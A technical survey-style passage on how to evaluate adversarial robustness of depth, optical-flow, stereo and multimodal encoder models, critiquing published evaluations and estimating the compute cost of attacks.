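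A very large ε should break the model. If an attack without a limit fails, the tester is applying it incorrectly, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). An unlimited attack should reduce a classifier's accuracy to 0%. Depth and flow errors have no such fixed end point, but the tester can work one out, because an unlimited attacker can replace the photograph with any other. An untargeted attack on depth should therefore do at least as much damage as swapping in a picture of a different street. An attack on flow can make the two frames identical, and a working network then estimates almost no motion. If an unlimited attack aims for zero motion and the estimated motion is still far from zero, the attack is faulty.

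More steps and restarts should not change the result much. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the number of steps as well as against the budget. Even the well-behaved classifier described above fell from 76.31% accuracy after a one-step attack to 43.65% after 20 steps, so a tester who stopped after one step would have badly overrated it. The Monodepth2 researchers tried between 200 and 1,000 steps and settled on 500 because 800 and 1,000 made little difference.

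Random perturbations and perturbations built on another model are useful comparisons for a gradient attack. An attacker with the model's gradients could use either, so neither should be more effective than the gradient attack.

The tester should also try several losses and keep the strongest result for each input. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes defended classifiers where one part of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the attack in a poor direction. Four such classifiers showed none of the warning signs on the 2018 list, yet common attacks made them look more robust than they were. For depth, the tester could use absolute and relative error. For flow, the endpoint error and the cosine loss are both worth running with more than one target, because the cosine loss had no effect on RAFT with one target but moved its output furthest with another.

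Finally, the attack should be adaptive. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) examines a defence that adds random noise inside the network. This defence also showed none of the warning signs, but it failed once the attacker averaged the gradient over many random draws. A test that fails one of the earlier checks is unreliable, but passing them all doesn't show that the model is robust. The lens-scratch researchers used an adaptive attack when they searched for a new scratch against their retrained network.

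### A model that does better under attack

*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fail the first check. The paper studies UniBind, a shared-embedding encoder, which turns photographs, sound, thermal images and other inputs into vectors in one common space. UniBind classifies an input by finding the class whose reference vector points in the most similar direction.

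The defence, called calibration, leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a small network, or head, after it. The head first learns to reproduce the encoder's output on clean inputs. It then trains on attacked inputs, with a separate head for each modality. In the version shown here, the head learns to give each attacked input its correct class.

| Input | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
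|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal images | 74.5% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Point clouds | 31.0% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| Sound | 40.1% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 63.8% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 4.7% |

Only the results for photographs are as expected. For thermal images, accuracy rises with the attack budget to as much as 98.6%, 24 points above the clean accuracy of 74.5%. A worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy above the clean level, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The calibrated model's true accuracy under attack is therefore at most 74.5% at every budget, and may be far lower.

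The explanation depends on which model the attacks were built against. Liao and colleagues define their attacks on the frozen encoder and its reference vectors, without the head. They made the attacked training inputs in advance, with a single attack at 8/255. Their training formulas include a search for the worst perturbation for the calibrated model, but the experiments they describe don't. They also never state that they regenerated the test attacks against the calibrated model, so the paper doesn't settle which model those attacks targeted.

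The scores suggest that Liao and colleagues did not attack the calibrated model directly. They tested with AutoAttack, which normally attacks only the inputs that the tested model gets right and counts the rest as errors. Run that way on the calibrated model, it could not have returned an accuracy above 74.5%, the model's accuracy before the attack. They most likely built the attacked images against the original encoder and then gave the same images to the calibrated model.

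In that case, the head may simply have learned to undo a familiar attack. The thermal dataset has only two classes, person and background, so an attack can only push a prediction from one to the other. Without the head, accuracy under attack was 8.9%, 1.6% and 0.2% at the three budgets. Swapping every answer would raise these figures to 91.1%, 98.4% and 99.8%, close to the 93.0%, 97.6% and 98.6% in the table. A head that swapped every answer would do badly on clean images, so this one must also respond to traces of the attack. Those traces grow stronger with ε, and the head was trained at the largest budget, which would explain why it does best there.

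Researchers call this effect label leakage, because an attack that uses the true label can leave information about that label in the input. Kurakin and colleagues first described it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), for classifiers they had trained and tested on FGSM examples. In their experiments, the effect disappeared with iterative attacks, whose results are harder to predict. Liao and colleagues used an iterative attack, so the earlier finding is some evidence against label leakage as the explanation here. But an attack on a fixed encoder with two classes may be predictable however many steps it takes.

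*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) is a closer parallel, as it finds label leakage in defences that correct a frozen model's features. The leakage could raise the reported accuracy under attack above the model's clean accuracy there too. The researchers avoid this by attacking only the images that the undefended model classifies correctly. That corrects the scoring, but the label could still leak to a defence through the remaining images. Attacking the encoder and head together is the better test. This should be easy with Liao and colleagues' model, because the head is small and an attacker can backpropagate through it.

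If they did regenerate the attacks, the numbers are no more reassuring, because the attack would then have made most of the misclassified thermal images easier to classify, which means it failed.

### Removing patches before estimating flow

The clearest adaptive test for optical flow is in *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023). The paper tests two defences that look for adversarial patches and remove them before the flow network processes the frames, and describes such defences in its subtitle as "an empty promise". Both divide each frame into overlapping blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and flag those with the strongest changes in brightness or colour, because adversarial patches tend to have high contrast. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) then darkens the flagged areas, while Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) checks the flagged pixels again and fills them in with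 surrounding colours.

An ordinary gradient attack can't see through either defence. Choosing blocks by a threshold has no useful derivative, and once LGS has darkened a pixel to black, small changes to that pixel have no effect. To get around this, Scheurer and colleagues ran the defence normally in the forward pass but used simple approximations of these steps in the backward pass. For the block selection, for example, they pretended that the output equalled the input. They also added a penalty to the attack's loss:

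average cosine between clean and attacked flow + α · (strength of the changes within the patch)

The first term pushes the attack to reverse the flow, as in the attack by Ranjan and colleagues. The second term favours smooth patches, which the defence may not detect. For ILP, the second term uses second derivatives because ILP uses them to detect patches.

They optimised patches 100 pixels wide for seven networks and tested them on KITTI. The table shows how far, in pixels, each patch moved the flow outside its own area, compared with the same model's output without a patch. FlowFormer is a transformer-based network.

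| Network | No defence, ordinary patch | LGS, ordinary patch | LGS, adaptive patch | ILP, ordinary patch | ILP, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 73.74 | 3.75 | 23.36 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| PWC-Net | 2.17 | 3.34 | 4.13 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| FlowFormer | 0.57 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

Against adaptive patches, LGS removes about two-thirds of the attack's effect and ILP only a quarter. A tester who used only FlowNetC and ordinary patches would conclude that both defences remove about 95%. Changing the network worked better than either defence, since an ordinary patch moved the output of undefended Robust FlowNetC by only 1.78 pixels.

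For the other six networks, both defences made the scores worse, even against ordinary patches. They also made flow less accurate on frames without a patch. RAFT's endpoint error (EPE) rose from 0.63 to 1.42 pixels with LGS and to 1.36 with ILP, because both remove edges and textures that the network needs for matching.

This damage explains much of why the defences score poorly on robustness. They measure contrast relative to the rest of the frame, so adding a high-contrast patch can make them filter cars and buildings less. The network then gets those details back, which changes its flow. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this with a plain checkerboard that they had not optimised. It changed undefended RAFT's output by 0.19 pixels, but by 1.45 with LGS and 1.53 with ILP, about as much as the adaptive patches did.

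In some places the change was an improvement. RAFT with LGS, for example, estimated a car's motion better with the patch than without it. The score measures the distance from the model's own unattacked output, so it counts a correction as harm. For RAFT, the scores show that the defence makes the output unstable, but not that the patch makes it less accurate. A tester should also report the error against the true flow.

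Adaptive patches were not always the strongest against the defence they were designed for. When ILP protected Robust FlowNetC, patches designed for ILP moved the output by 3.25 pixels, while patches designed for LGS moved it by 4.21. Optimising against ILP should have produced a patch at least as harmful as the LGS one. The results for adaptive patches are therefore lower bounds on the harm an attack could do, and a tester should try every available patch on every defence.

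### Averaging over shifted copies

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* proposes a defence that needs no training. The defence shifts the image by up to d pixels in every direction, computes the network's features for each shifted copy, realigns the features and averages them. There are 25 copies when d = 2 and 49 when d = 3.

The idea is that a perturbation depends on its exact alignment with the network's grid, so its effects on the copies should partly cancel. If the effects on 25 copies were unrelated, averaging would reduce them to 1/√25, or 20%, of their usual size. But in an image classifier, the researchers measured average correlations of up to 0.41 between the copies. If every pair had a correlation of 0.35, about 61% of the effect would remain.

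The headline results are a 71.9% reduction in error for stereo matching, 68.3% for depth and 29.2% for optical flow. The first two look weaker on other measures:

- For stereo, the defence cut the average disparity error from 64.0 to 18.0 pixels under a PGD attack with ε = 0.005. However, 71% of pixels still counted as wrong, compared with 85% before. An older defence, randomised smoothing, did better in this test, with an average error of 11.1 pixels.
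- For depth, the 68.3% refers to squared relative error in the smaller of two DINOv2 models. The attack raised that model's RMSE from 0.40 to 0.65 m, and the defence lowered it to 0.56 m. In the larger model, the defence recovered only 7% of the lost RMSE.

The depth attack also looks weak. Silva and colleagues used the same dataset, budget and family of models, and their attack raised the RMSE to at least 2.6 m. The heads and model sizes may differ, but a fourfold gap suggests that the ten-step attack was far from the worst case. The defence might not recover the same share of the error under a stronger attack.

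The researchers ran an adaptive attack on an adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under PGD with 100 steps, the classifier's accuracy was 46.4% without the defence and 55.2% with it. When the attacker knew every shift and used the gradients of every copy, accuracy with the defence fell to 52.4%, so about a third of the gain disappeared.

They report no such test for depth, stereo or flow. They describe using FGSM and PGD on those tasks but don't mention the shifted copies, so the results appear to show only how well the defence resists an attacker who doesn't know about it. The loss could be larger than on CIFAR-10, because the depth, stereo and flow networks seem to have had no adversarial training to protect them if the defence fails.

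The researchers count the memory an adaptive attack needs as an advantage of the defence. With 49 copies, attacking one image of 224 × 224 pixels took 10.6 GB instead of 346 MB, which they consider impractical on standard hardware. But many consumer graphics cards have more than 10.6 GB. An attacker can also save memory by computing the average first and then backpropagating through one copy at a time, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. That takes longer, but someone who optimises a patch or universal perturbation has to do it only once. The attack by Ranjan and colleagues already varies the patch's position at random, so a shift of two or three pixels may hardly affect it.

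Anyone who repeats the flow test should also check how the attack starts. When no true flow is available, the test uses the network's own prediction as the reference. The endpoint error on the unchanged frames is then exactly zero and has no useful gradient, so the attack needs to start from a small random perturbation.

### Checking one modality against another

A system can compare two kinds of data and raise an alarm if they disagree, instead of repairing the input. This should make the attack harder, because the perturbation must cause a large error while keeping the two sources consistent. If the second source is a sensor that the attacker can't reach, such a perturbation may not exist.

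In their crowd-counting study, Liu and colleagues measure how much a trusted depth map helps to detect attacks. Their network computes crowd density and depth from the same features, so an attack that alters the count will usually also push the depth estimate away from the trusted map.

In each test, Liu and colleagues attacked a quarter of the image and scored the detector by dividing the number of pixels that were both attacked and flagged by the number that were either. A perfect detector would score 1, and flagging half of all pixels at random would score 0.20. On their largest dataset, an attacker who didn't know about the detector raised the average counting error from 4.3 to 64.6 people, and the detector scored 0.58.

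They then gave the attacker access to the check. This attacker maximises

(error in density) − λ · (error in depth)

where a larger λ puts more weight on staying hidden. The results for 19 steps are:

| λ | Average counting error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.8 people | 0.45 |
| 1 | 36.7 people | 0.36 |
| 100 | 14.8 people | 0.30 |

The attacker has to do less damage to be harder to detect, which supports the argument for the check. But even the most cautious attack more than tripled the normal counting error, and its detection score was not far above the random score.

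The scores also leave the rate of false alarms unclear. A score of 0.58 could mean that the detector finds 58% of the attacked pixels and flags nothing else, or that it finds all of them and also flags about a quarter of the untouched ones. Since every attacked test image contained some tampering, the scores don't show how often the system would raise an alarm when there is no attack.

Liu and colleagues also consider an attacker who can alter the trusted depth map. For a fixed camera, they record the smallest and largest depth seen at each pixel during training and flag any value outside that range. They tested this by changing every depth value in a map by the same percentage of the map's average depth. Detection accuracy was over 90% even for a 1% shift.

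A uniform shift is easy to detect, though, because a wall or an empty floor always has nearly the same depth. A better attack would choose the value at each pixel separately. Suppose the floor at one pixel is 12 m away, people have walked past there at 9 m, and the attack on the photograph makes the network estimate 10 m. The attacker writes 10 m into the trusted map. The two depths now agree, and 10 m lies within the recorded range, so neither check detects the attack. Where the range is narrow, the attacker can choose the nearest allowed value and adjust the photograph to match. Liu and colleagues recognise that choosing values pixel by pixel could defeat the first check, and expect the range check to catch it, but they tested only the uniform shift. A moving robot could not use the range check in this form, because the place each pixel shows keeps changing.

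An attacker may not need access to the trusted map if both sources depend on the same camera. The attacks on Monodepth2 could steer a whole depth map close to a chosen target, using 500 steps and a smaller budget than Liu and colleagues allowed. An attacker could use the same method to aim for the correct depth map while using another loss to change the count. The shared encoder may make this difficult, but 19 steps are too few to show that. A single patch has also misled depth and flow networks at once, and Tu and colleagues' car-roof objects fooled a detector through its camera and lidar together. The odd-one-out defence has the same weakness because it assumes only one input is false.

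To test a consistency check adaptively, the tester maximises the error while keeping the disagreement between the two sources just below the alarm threshold. The tester should first set that threshold on ordinary data, at an acceptable false-alarm rate, and then run the test once for an attacker who controls one source and once for an attacker who controls both.

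## What an evaluation costs in compute

More steps, restarts, losses and budgets all make a robustness test more reliable, and each one multiplies its cost. The natural unit of cost is the gradient pass, one forward and one backward run of the model. For one attack, the total is

gradient passes = inputs × steps × passes per step × restarts × budgets × models

Each additional loss, target or type of attack adds another product of this kind.

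### A worked example

PCFA, the flow attack that optimises a new perturbation for each pair of frames, normally takes 20 steps. Schmalfuss and colleagues count ten backward passes in each PCFA step and one in each I-FGSM step. On 200 KITTI test pairs, PCFA therefore needs 200 × 20 × 10 = 40,000 backward passes for one model at one budget, while ten-step I-FGSM needs 200 × 10 = 2,000.

| Test on 200 pairs | Ten-step I-FGSM | PCFA |
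|---|---|---|
| One model, one budget | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Five models, five budgets | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 57 models, one budget | 114,000 | 2,280,000 |

The middle row matches the size of the comparison by Schmalfuss and colleagues, except that some of their I-FGSM attacks took up to 25 steps. The last row uses the number of checkpoints in FlowBench, by Agnihotri and colleagues. Testing every checkpoint against each of the nine attacks on each of the three datasets would take 1,539 runs.

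In the CosPGD paper, Agnihotri and colleagues ran CosPGD and PCFA for 20 steps each and found that they performed similarly. If CosPGD took its usual one gradient pass per step, it matched PCFA with a tenth of the computation.

Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised a universal perturbation for 25 rounds through the training pairs, with one ten-pass step for each batch of four pairs. For 200 training pairs, this is equivalent to 200 × 25 × 10 = 50,000 passes on single pairs, slightly more than the 40,000 for separate perturbations. But testing the finished perturbation on a new pair takes only a forward run, whereas PCFA would need another 200 gradient passes.

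### Why depth and flow cost more than classification

A typical classifier takes one image of 224 × 224 pixels, while a flow network tested on KITTI takes two frames of 1242 × 375 pixels, about 19 times as many pixels in total. Depth and flow networks also run more of their layers at high resolution, because they have to produce a value for every pixel. A classifier only has to produce one label, so it can reduce the resolution of its features quickly.

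Matching adds computation that grows even faster with frame size. RAFT computes a similarity score between every position in the first frame and every position in the second, at one-eighth of the image resolution. A frame of 384 × 1280 pixels gives 48 × 160 = 7,680 positions, and so 7,680² ≈ 59 million scores. At four bytes each, they take up 236 MB. Doubling the height and width of the frames would multiply the number of scores by 16.

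The number of weights is a poor guide to the computing resources an attack needs. Bauer and colleagues list about 5.3 million weights for RAFT and 163 million for FlowNet2. RAFT's weights take up only 21 MB, less than a tenth of the memory for its matching scores.

Repeated refinement adds to the memory an attack needs. In ordinary use, a network can discard the intermediate results of each refinement once the next one begins. Backpropagation needs the results of all of them, so memory grows with the number of refinements. The medium and large versions of SEA-RAFT, a successor to RAFT, have the same weights, but the medium version refines its estimate four times and the large one twelve times. Attacking the large version therefore takes about three times as much memory for the refinement steps.

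Running the model with fewer refinements would save memory but change the model being tested. Bauer and colleagues found that the large version of SEA-RAFT was more accurate than the medium one but had lower effective robustness. A tester can instead use fewer refinements to compute the gradient and the full number to score the attack. The attack may be weaker, but any error it causes is an error of the original model.

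Gradient checkpointing saves memory without weakening the attack. The software stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which adds roughly one extra forward run. Checkpointing is worth trying before replacing part of the system, which is what Hasenbalg did when the larger stereo network did not fit into memory.

### Measured run times

Agnihotri and colleagues timed attacks on RAFT using a single V100, a data-centre graphics card from 2017. The table gives their run times for PGD on KITTI and the average distance, in pixels, by which PGD and CosPGD moved the estimated flow. Both attacks used zero motion as the target and a budget of 8/255.

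| Steps | Run time, PGD | Flow moved by PGD | Flow moved by CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9 min | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 7.7 min | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 12.2 min | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| 20 | 21.0 min | 24.6 | 25.8 |
| 40 | 37.5 min | 25.0 | 27.4 |

CosPGD took 38.3 minutes for 40 steps, almost the same as PGD. The paper's timing table lists KITTI 2012, while the rest of the paper refers to KITTI 2015. Both sets have about 200 annotated pairs, so the discrepancy hardly affects the time per pair.

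Going from 3 to 40 steps added 31.6 minutes, or about 51 seconds per step. With 200 pairs, that is about a quarter of a second per gradient pass. At this speed, PCFA would take about 2.8 hours for one model and 6.6 days for 57, while ten-step I-FGSM would take about 8 minutes for one model and 8 hours for 57. These figures are rough because, as Schmalfuss and colleagues note, run time depends mainly on the network under attack. A newer card would be faster.

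Compute time depends as much on the dataset as on the attack. A 40-step PGD attack took 558 minutes on the two versions of Sintel, about 15 times as long as on KITTI. Running PCFA on 57 models on Sintel would take about 100 days on one V100.

Depth estimation from a single image can take much less compute. The attacks on Monodepth2 took about 12 seconds per photograph for 500 steps, or 0.024 seconds per step. The hardware differs, so the comparison with RAFT is loose, but a tenfold gap helps explain how a depth study could run 500 steps when flow studies often stop at 20 or 40.

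### Fewer steps and weaker attacks

Running fewer attack steps makes a model look more robust than it is. In the table above, three steps of CosPGD moved the flow only 41% as far as 40 steps did. With a step size of 0.01, three steps can change a pixel by at most 0.03, just short of the 0.031 budget. Run time also falls by a smaller proportion than the number of steps, because more than three minutes of each run do not depend on the step count. Cutting PGD from ten steps to three removes 70% of the gradient passes but only about half of the run time.

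Doubling PGD from 20 to 40 steps moved the flow only 0.4 pixels further, which suggests that the attack had nearly converged. But CosPGD moved it further in 20 steps than PGD did in 40. A tester whose PGD results have levelled off should therefore try another loss before running more steps.

An attack with too few steps can also rank models' robustness in the wrong order. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked two segmentation networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3, with a version of PGD designed for segmentation. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true regions, which is higher for a more robust model. After three steps, PSPNet scored 9.2% and DeepLabV3 6.8%, but after 100 steps, PSPNet scored 0.8% and DeepLabV3 2.2%. The researchers say that CosPGD gives the right order even with few steps, but in their results table, PSPNet still has the higher overlap under CosPGD after three and five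 steps, and the order changes only at ten.

The number of steps an attack needs also depends on the budget. The same paper tests a segmentation network that its developers had adversarially trained at 4/255. These are its overlap scores under CosPGD:

| Budget | 10 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| 8/255 | 43.7% | 39.5% |
| 12/255 | 21.5% | 12.7% |
| 16/255 | 11.2% | 2.9% |

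Using thirty times as much computation made almost no difference to the score at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but removed about three-quarters of the remaining score at 16/255. A tester who checks convergence only at the smallest budget could therefore choose far too few steps for larger ones.

Choosing an attack that needs less compute has the same effect as cutting steps. The five networks that Schmalfuss and colleagues tested looked more robust under FGSM and the patch attack by Ranjan and colleagues than under PCFA.

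Patch attacks need extra compute because the tester has to search for the worst position. Schrodi and colleagues moved their patches in steps of 25 pixels to save computation. For a patch 102 pixels wide in an image of 384 × 1280 pixels, this gives about 12 × 48 = 576 positions, or 115,200 forward runs for 200 image pairs. Trying every pixel would take about 334,000 positions per pair. The coarse grid can miss the worst position and so slightly understate the damage.

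They reduced compute further by running the position search with only some patches. For Robust FlowNetC, they optimised more than 20 patches of each size and kept the three that caused the largest average error. This is sensible because it reserves the compute-heavy search for the most promising patches, though a patch with a modest average error could still cause the largest error at one particular position.

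### Smaller images

Schrodi and colleagues shrank KITTI images to 256 × 640 pixels for their attacks on whole frames, "due to computational limitations". These images have a third as many pixels as the ones they used for patch attacks. In RAFT, this cuts the number of matching scores to a ninth and the memory they take up to 26 MB.

Smaller images usually make a flow network look more robust. Shrinking a frame from 1242 to 640 pixels across reduces a horizontal motion of 30 pixels to about 15, so an attack that erases the motion causes about half the measured error unless the tester scales the flow back up. The attacker also has fewer pixels to change, which weakens the attack.

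The bias can go the other way if shrinking removes details the network needs for matching. Thin poles and distant people may almost disappear, and a network trained on larger images may already be less accurate before the attack. The tester can check by attacking a few pairs at both resolutions and comparing the share of the motion that remains. If the deployed system shrinks its camera frames, the tester should attack the full-size frames and backpropagate through the resizing.

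### Fewer inputs

Testing on fewer inputs makes an average less precise, but doesn't push it in a particular direction if the tester chooses them at random. For an accuracy p measured on n independent inputs, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.6 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors on each side, so a measured accuracy of 50% means roughly 47% to 53%. At a measured accuracy of 90%, the range is about 88% to 92%. Halving the error takes four times as many inputs, and so four times the computation.

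Liao and colleagues tested their multimodal encoders on 2,000 inputs from each dataset with 1,000 classes and 1,000 inputs from each of the others. They limited the samples because they attacked most inputs with the four parts of AutoAttack at three budgets, or up to 12 attacks per input. With 2,000 inputs, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 50% is about 2.2 points each way. Sampling error is far too small to explain why accuracy on their thermal images rose from 74.5% to 98.6% under attack.

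Small differences between models need more care. If two models each have an accuracy near 50% on separate samples of 1,000 inputs, the 95% range for the difference is about 4.4 points each way. Testing both on the same inputs can narrow it. Suppose only the first model is right on 40 of 1,000 inputs, and only the second is right on another 20. The first model leads by 2 points, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the lead is probably real. To calculate this range, the tester has to save each model's result for every input.

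Depth and flow errors vary more between inputs, because one scene with fast motion can dominate the average. If the endpoint error has a standard deviation of 20 pixels across pairs, the standard error is 20/√200 = 1.4 pixels for 200 pairs but 20/√10 = 6.3 pixels for ten. Schrodi and colleagues used ten random pairs to measure their targeted attacks, again to save computation. Ten pairs are enough to show that an attacker can steer the flow towards a target, but too few to rank networks that perform similarly. Neighbouring frames of one video also provide less information than independent scenes, because they show almost the same thing.

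A worst case reported from a small sample is biased low, because the largest error among ten pairs can only stay the same or grow when the tester adds more pairs.

### Fewer models and cheaper kinds of test

Testing fewer models weakens conclusions about what makes a model robust, though it does not bias the result for any one model. DispBench includes only two networks for KITTI 2015 because there were not enough resources to train more. Two points always lie on a straight line, so two networks can't show whether accuracy and robustness are related. Relying on published weights may also favour popular or older designs, and nobody can tell in advance which way that shifts the result.

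Bauer and colleagues saved compute differently, by testing 20 models with only one attack (PCFA at its default settings), one target and one dataset. This is a reasonable way to look for a pattern across designs, but it is less useful for predicting how any single model would respond to another target. With RAFT, for example, the reversed-flow target moved the output much further than the zero-motion target did.

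Tests with ordinary image corruptions need no gradients, so a tester only has to run the model forwards. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) provides 20,000 ready-made images with 20 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and weather, for testing flow, scene flow and stereo. The results are useful, but the corruptions do not adapt to the model, so a good score would overstate its robustness to an attacker.

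### How to spend a fixed budget

Suppose a tester has one flow model, 200 image pairs and a budget of 100,000 gradient passes, which would take about seven hours at RAFT's speed on a V100. The tester uses PGD with an L2 bound so that PCFA can run under the same limit. The following order starts with the checks that could invalidate everything else.

1. **Runs without gradients.** The tester reproduces the published error on clean frames and tries striped patches and common corruptions. Mistakes at this stage are expensive later. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the code for a published segmentation defence assumed pixel values from 0 to 1 when they actually ran from 0 to 255, so its reported results under attack were wrong and they had to repeat the experiments.
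2. **A pilot, 16,000 passes.** The tester attacks 20 random pairs at the largest budget for 200 steps, with two losses and two targets, and records the error every ten steps. This shows which loss works best and how many steps it needs. If the model has a defence, the attack must already be adaptive here.
3. **A different optimiser, 4,000 passes.** The tester runs PCFA on the same 20 pairs with one of the targets. If PCFA does clearly more damage than PGD, the tester should improve the main attack before using it on all the pairs.
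4. **The main run, 32,000 passes.** The tester attacks all 200 pairs at four budgets, with 40 steps each. If the pilot was still improving after 40 steps, it is better to use half the pairs and 80 steps.
5. **Restarts, 24,000 passes.** At the budget that best matches the threat model, the tester repeats the attack from three more random starting points.
6. **The most resistant pairs, 24,000 passes.** The tester picks the 60 pairs whose flow moved least and attacks each for 400 steps. These are the pairs where the attack is most likely to have failed. AutoAttack saves computation in a similar way, by concentrating on the inputs that its earlier attacks did not break.

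The tester keeps the strongest result for each pair and budget and reports the average over all 200 pairs, because the 60 resistant pairs alone are not representative.

When compute is limited, it is better to test fewer inputs than to run fewer attack steps. The tester can calculate the sampling error and report it with the result, but can't calculate how much a weak attack has missed. Adding inputs doesn't correct this, since three-step PGD on a million frame pairs would give a very precise average error that is still far too low.

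Adding models should usually be the last use of extra compute. The 40,000 passes for one PCFA test are also enough to run ten-step I-FGSM on 20 models, but all 20 results may overstate robustness. If the test is meant to choose between models, however, each one needs the same pairs and budgets from the start, and enough steps for its own error to level off. Giving every model the same number of steps is simpler, but it favours models that take longer to attack.

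## Which modalities current evaluations test and which they omit

Attacking a model with photographs gives no evidence about how it handles depth maps, if it accepts them, so a tester has to check which inputs an evaluation covered before relying on it. Liao and colleagues seem to have run the broadest evaluation of shared-embedding encoders so far. They attacked six modalities before adding their calibration defence, but these did not include depth maps or optical flow.

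### How a shared-embedding encoder classifies

A shared-embedding encoder places a photograph of a dog and a recording of barking close together in one vector space. Liao and colleagues tested three such encoders. ImageBind uses photographs to link the other modalities, LanguageBind uses text, and UniBind uses class descriptions from a language model.

Each class has a fixed reference vector, called the class centre. If φ(x) is the vector for input x and cₖ the centre of class k, the score for that class is the cosine of the angle between them:

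sₖ = φ(x) · cₖ / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖cₖ‖)

The encoder gives an image the label of the class with the highest score. If a photograph scores 0.34 for "dog", 0.31 for "wolf" and 0.12 for "car", the encoder labels it a dog.

An attacker only has to bring a wrong centre closer than the right one. If all vectors have length 1, the smallest change to φ(x) that lets class k draw level with the correct class y is

(s_y − sₖ) / ‖c_y − cₖ‖

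Suppose the centres for "dog" and "wolf" are 0.6 apart and those for "dog" and "car" are 1.0 apart. Changing the prediction from "dog" to "wolf" then takes a change of 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, while changing it to "car" takes 0.22/1.0 = 0.22. Without "wolf" in the list of classes, the attacker would need a change more than four times as large. The same encoder can therefore look more or less robust depending on the list.

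The score for the correct class alone is a poor measure of robustness. When thermal images were attacked at a strength of 8/255, UniBind's average score for the correct class rose from 0.10 to 0.14, but its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 0.2% because the images moved even closer to the centre of a wrong class.

### Results for six modalities

Liao and colleagues attacked the undefended encoders with AutoAttack at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives accuracy on one dataset per modality, without an attack and at the smallest budget. An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, and a point cloud is a list of points in space. Dashes mark inputs that Liao and colleagues list as unsupported.

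| Input | Classes | UniBind, clean | UniBind, 2/255 | ImageBind, clean | ImageBind, 2/255 | LanguageBind, clean | LanguageBind, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1,000 | 82.9% | 4.0% | 73.1% | 3.0% | 75.4% | 7.0% |
| Video | 101 | 74.3% | 20.3% | – | – | 71.5% | 0.4% |
| Event camera | 1,000 | 12.7% | 6.2% | – | – | – | – |
| Point clouds | 40 | 71.8% | 0.0% | – | – | – | – |
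| Thermal images | 2 | 72.9% | 8.9% | 80.0% | 17.5% | 80.3% | 21.3% |
| Sound | 50 | 70.6% | 7.7% | 57.1% | 6.9% | 94.7% | 10.9% |

All three encoders are fragile. The attack found a harmful perturbation for nearly every photograph they had classified correctly, and for every point cloud.

The table covers fewer inputs than the encoders accept. ImageBind also takes depth maps, but Liao and colleagues tested it only on photographs, thermal images and sound. Their introduction lists depth among the senses that modern systems combine, but they don't explain why they left it out of the experiments.

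### Why the scores don't rank modalities

Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs such as sound and point clouds are especially vulnerable. Their results don't support this for sound, because all three encoders kept more accuracy on sound than on photographs at a perturbation size of 2/255. For point clouds, their evidence comes from one encoder and one dataset.

The robustness ranking of modalities depends heavily on the encoder. For example, video would rank among the most robust modalities with UniBind but last with LanguageBind. At 2/255, UniBind kept 27% of its clean accuracy on video and 5% on photographs, while LanguageBind kept less than 1% on video and 9% on photographs.

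Several features of the test also make the rows hard to compare. The same ε limits changes in brightness for a photograph but changes in position for a point cloud. The number of classes varies from 2 to 1,000, so a random guess would be right about half the time on the thermal images and once in a thousand on the photographs. UniBind classified only one in eight event recordings correctly before any attack, so an attack could not lower its accuracy much.

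The test on thermal images was also weaker. Liao and colleagues left out two of AutoAttack's four attacks because the thermal dataset has only two classes. Including them could have lowered the measured accuracy but not raised it. ImageBind's thermal accuracy fell only from 17.5% at the smallest budget to 15.4% at the largest. UniBind's fell to almost zero under the same two attacks, so the attacks on ImageBind may have stalled.

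Finally, every attack had an L∞ bound, which lets the attacker change every value slightly. This bound is a poor match for some attacks, such as adding or deleting points in a point cloud, playing one short loud sound, or putting a hot object in front of a thermal camera. A modality that resists small changes everywhere could fail under one large local change, so the modalities might rank differently under another bound.

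### RLBind covers four of the same modalities

*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) tried to make LanguageBind more robust and tested it on photographs, sound, thermal images and video. LanguageBind also accepts depth, as Lu notes, but the experiments don't include it.

RLBind's training has two stages. The first adjusts the encoder so that an attacked input gets nearly the same vector as the original. The second also uses the class centres, training the encoder to choose the correct class for both versions of each input and to give both versions similar scores for every class. The table shows the version trained with a budget of 2/255.

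| Input | LanguageBind, clean | LanguageBind, 4/255 | RLBind, clean | RLBind, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 74.1% | 2.8% | 75.4% | 28.5% |
| Sound | 94.8% | 14.3% | 88.5% | 18.0% |
| Thermal images | 81.7% | 21.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Video | 42.7% | 0.1% | 45.3% | 24.7% |

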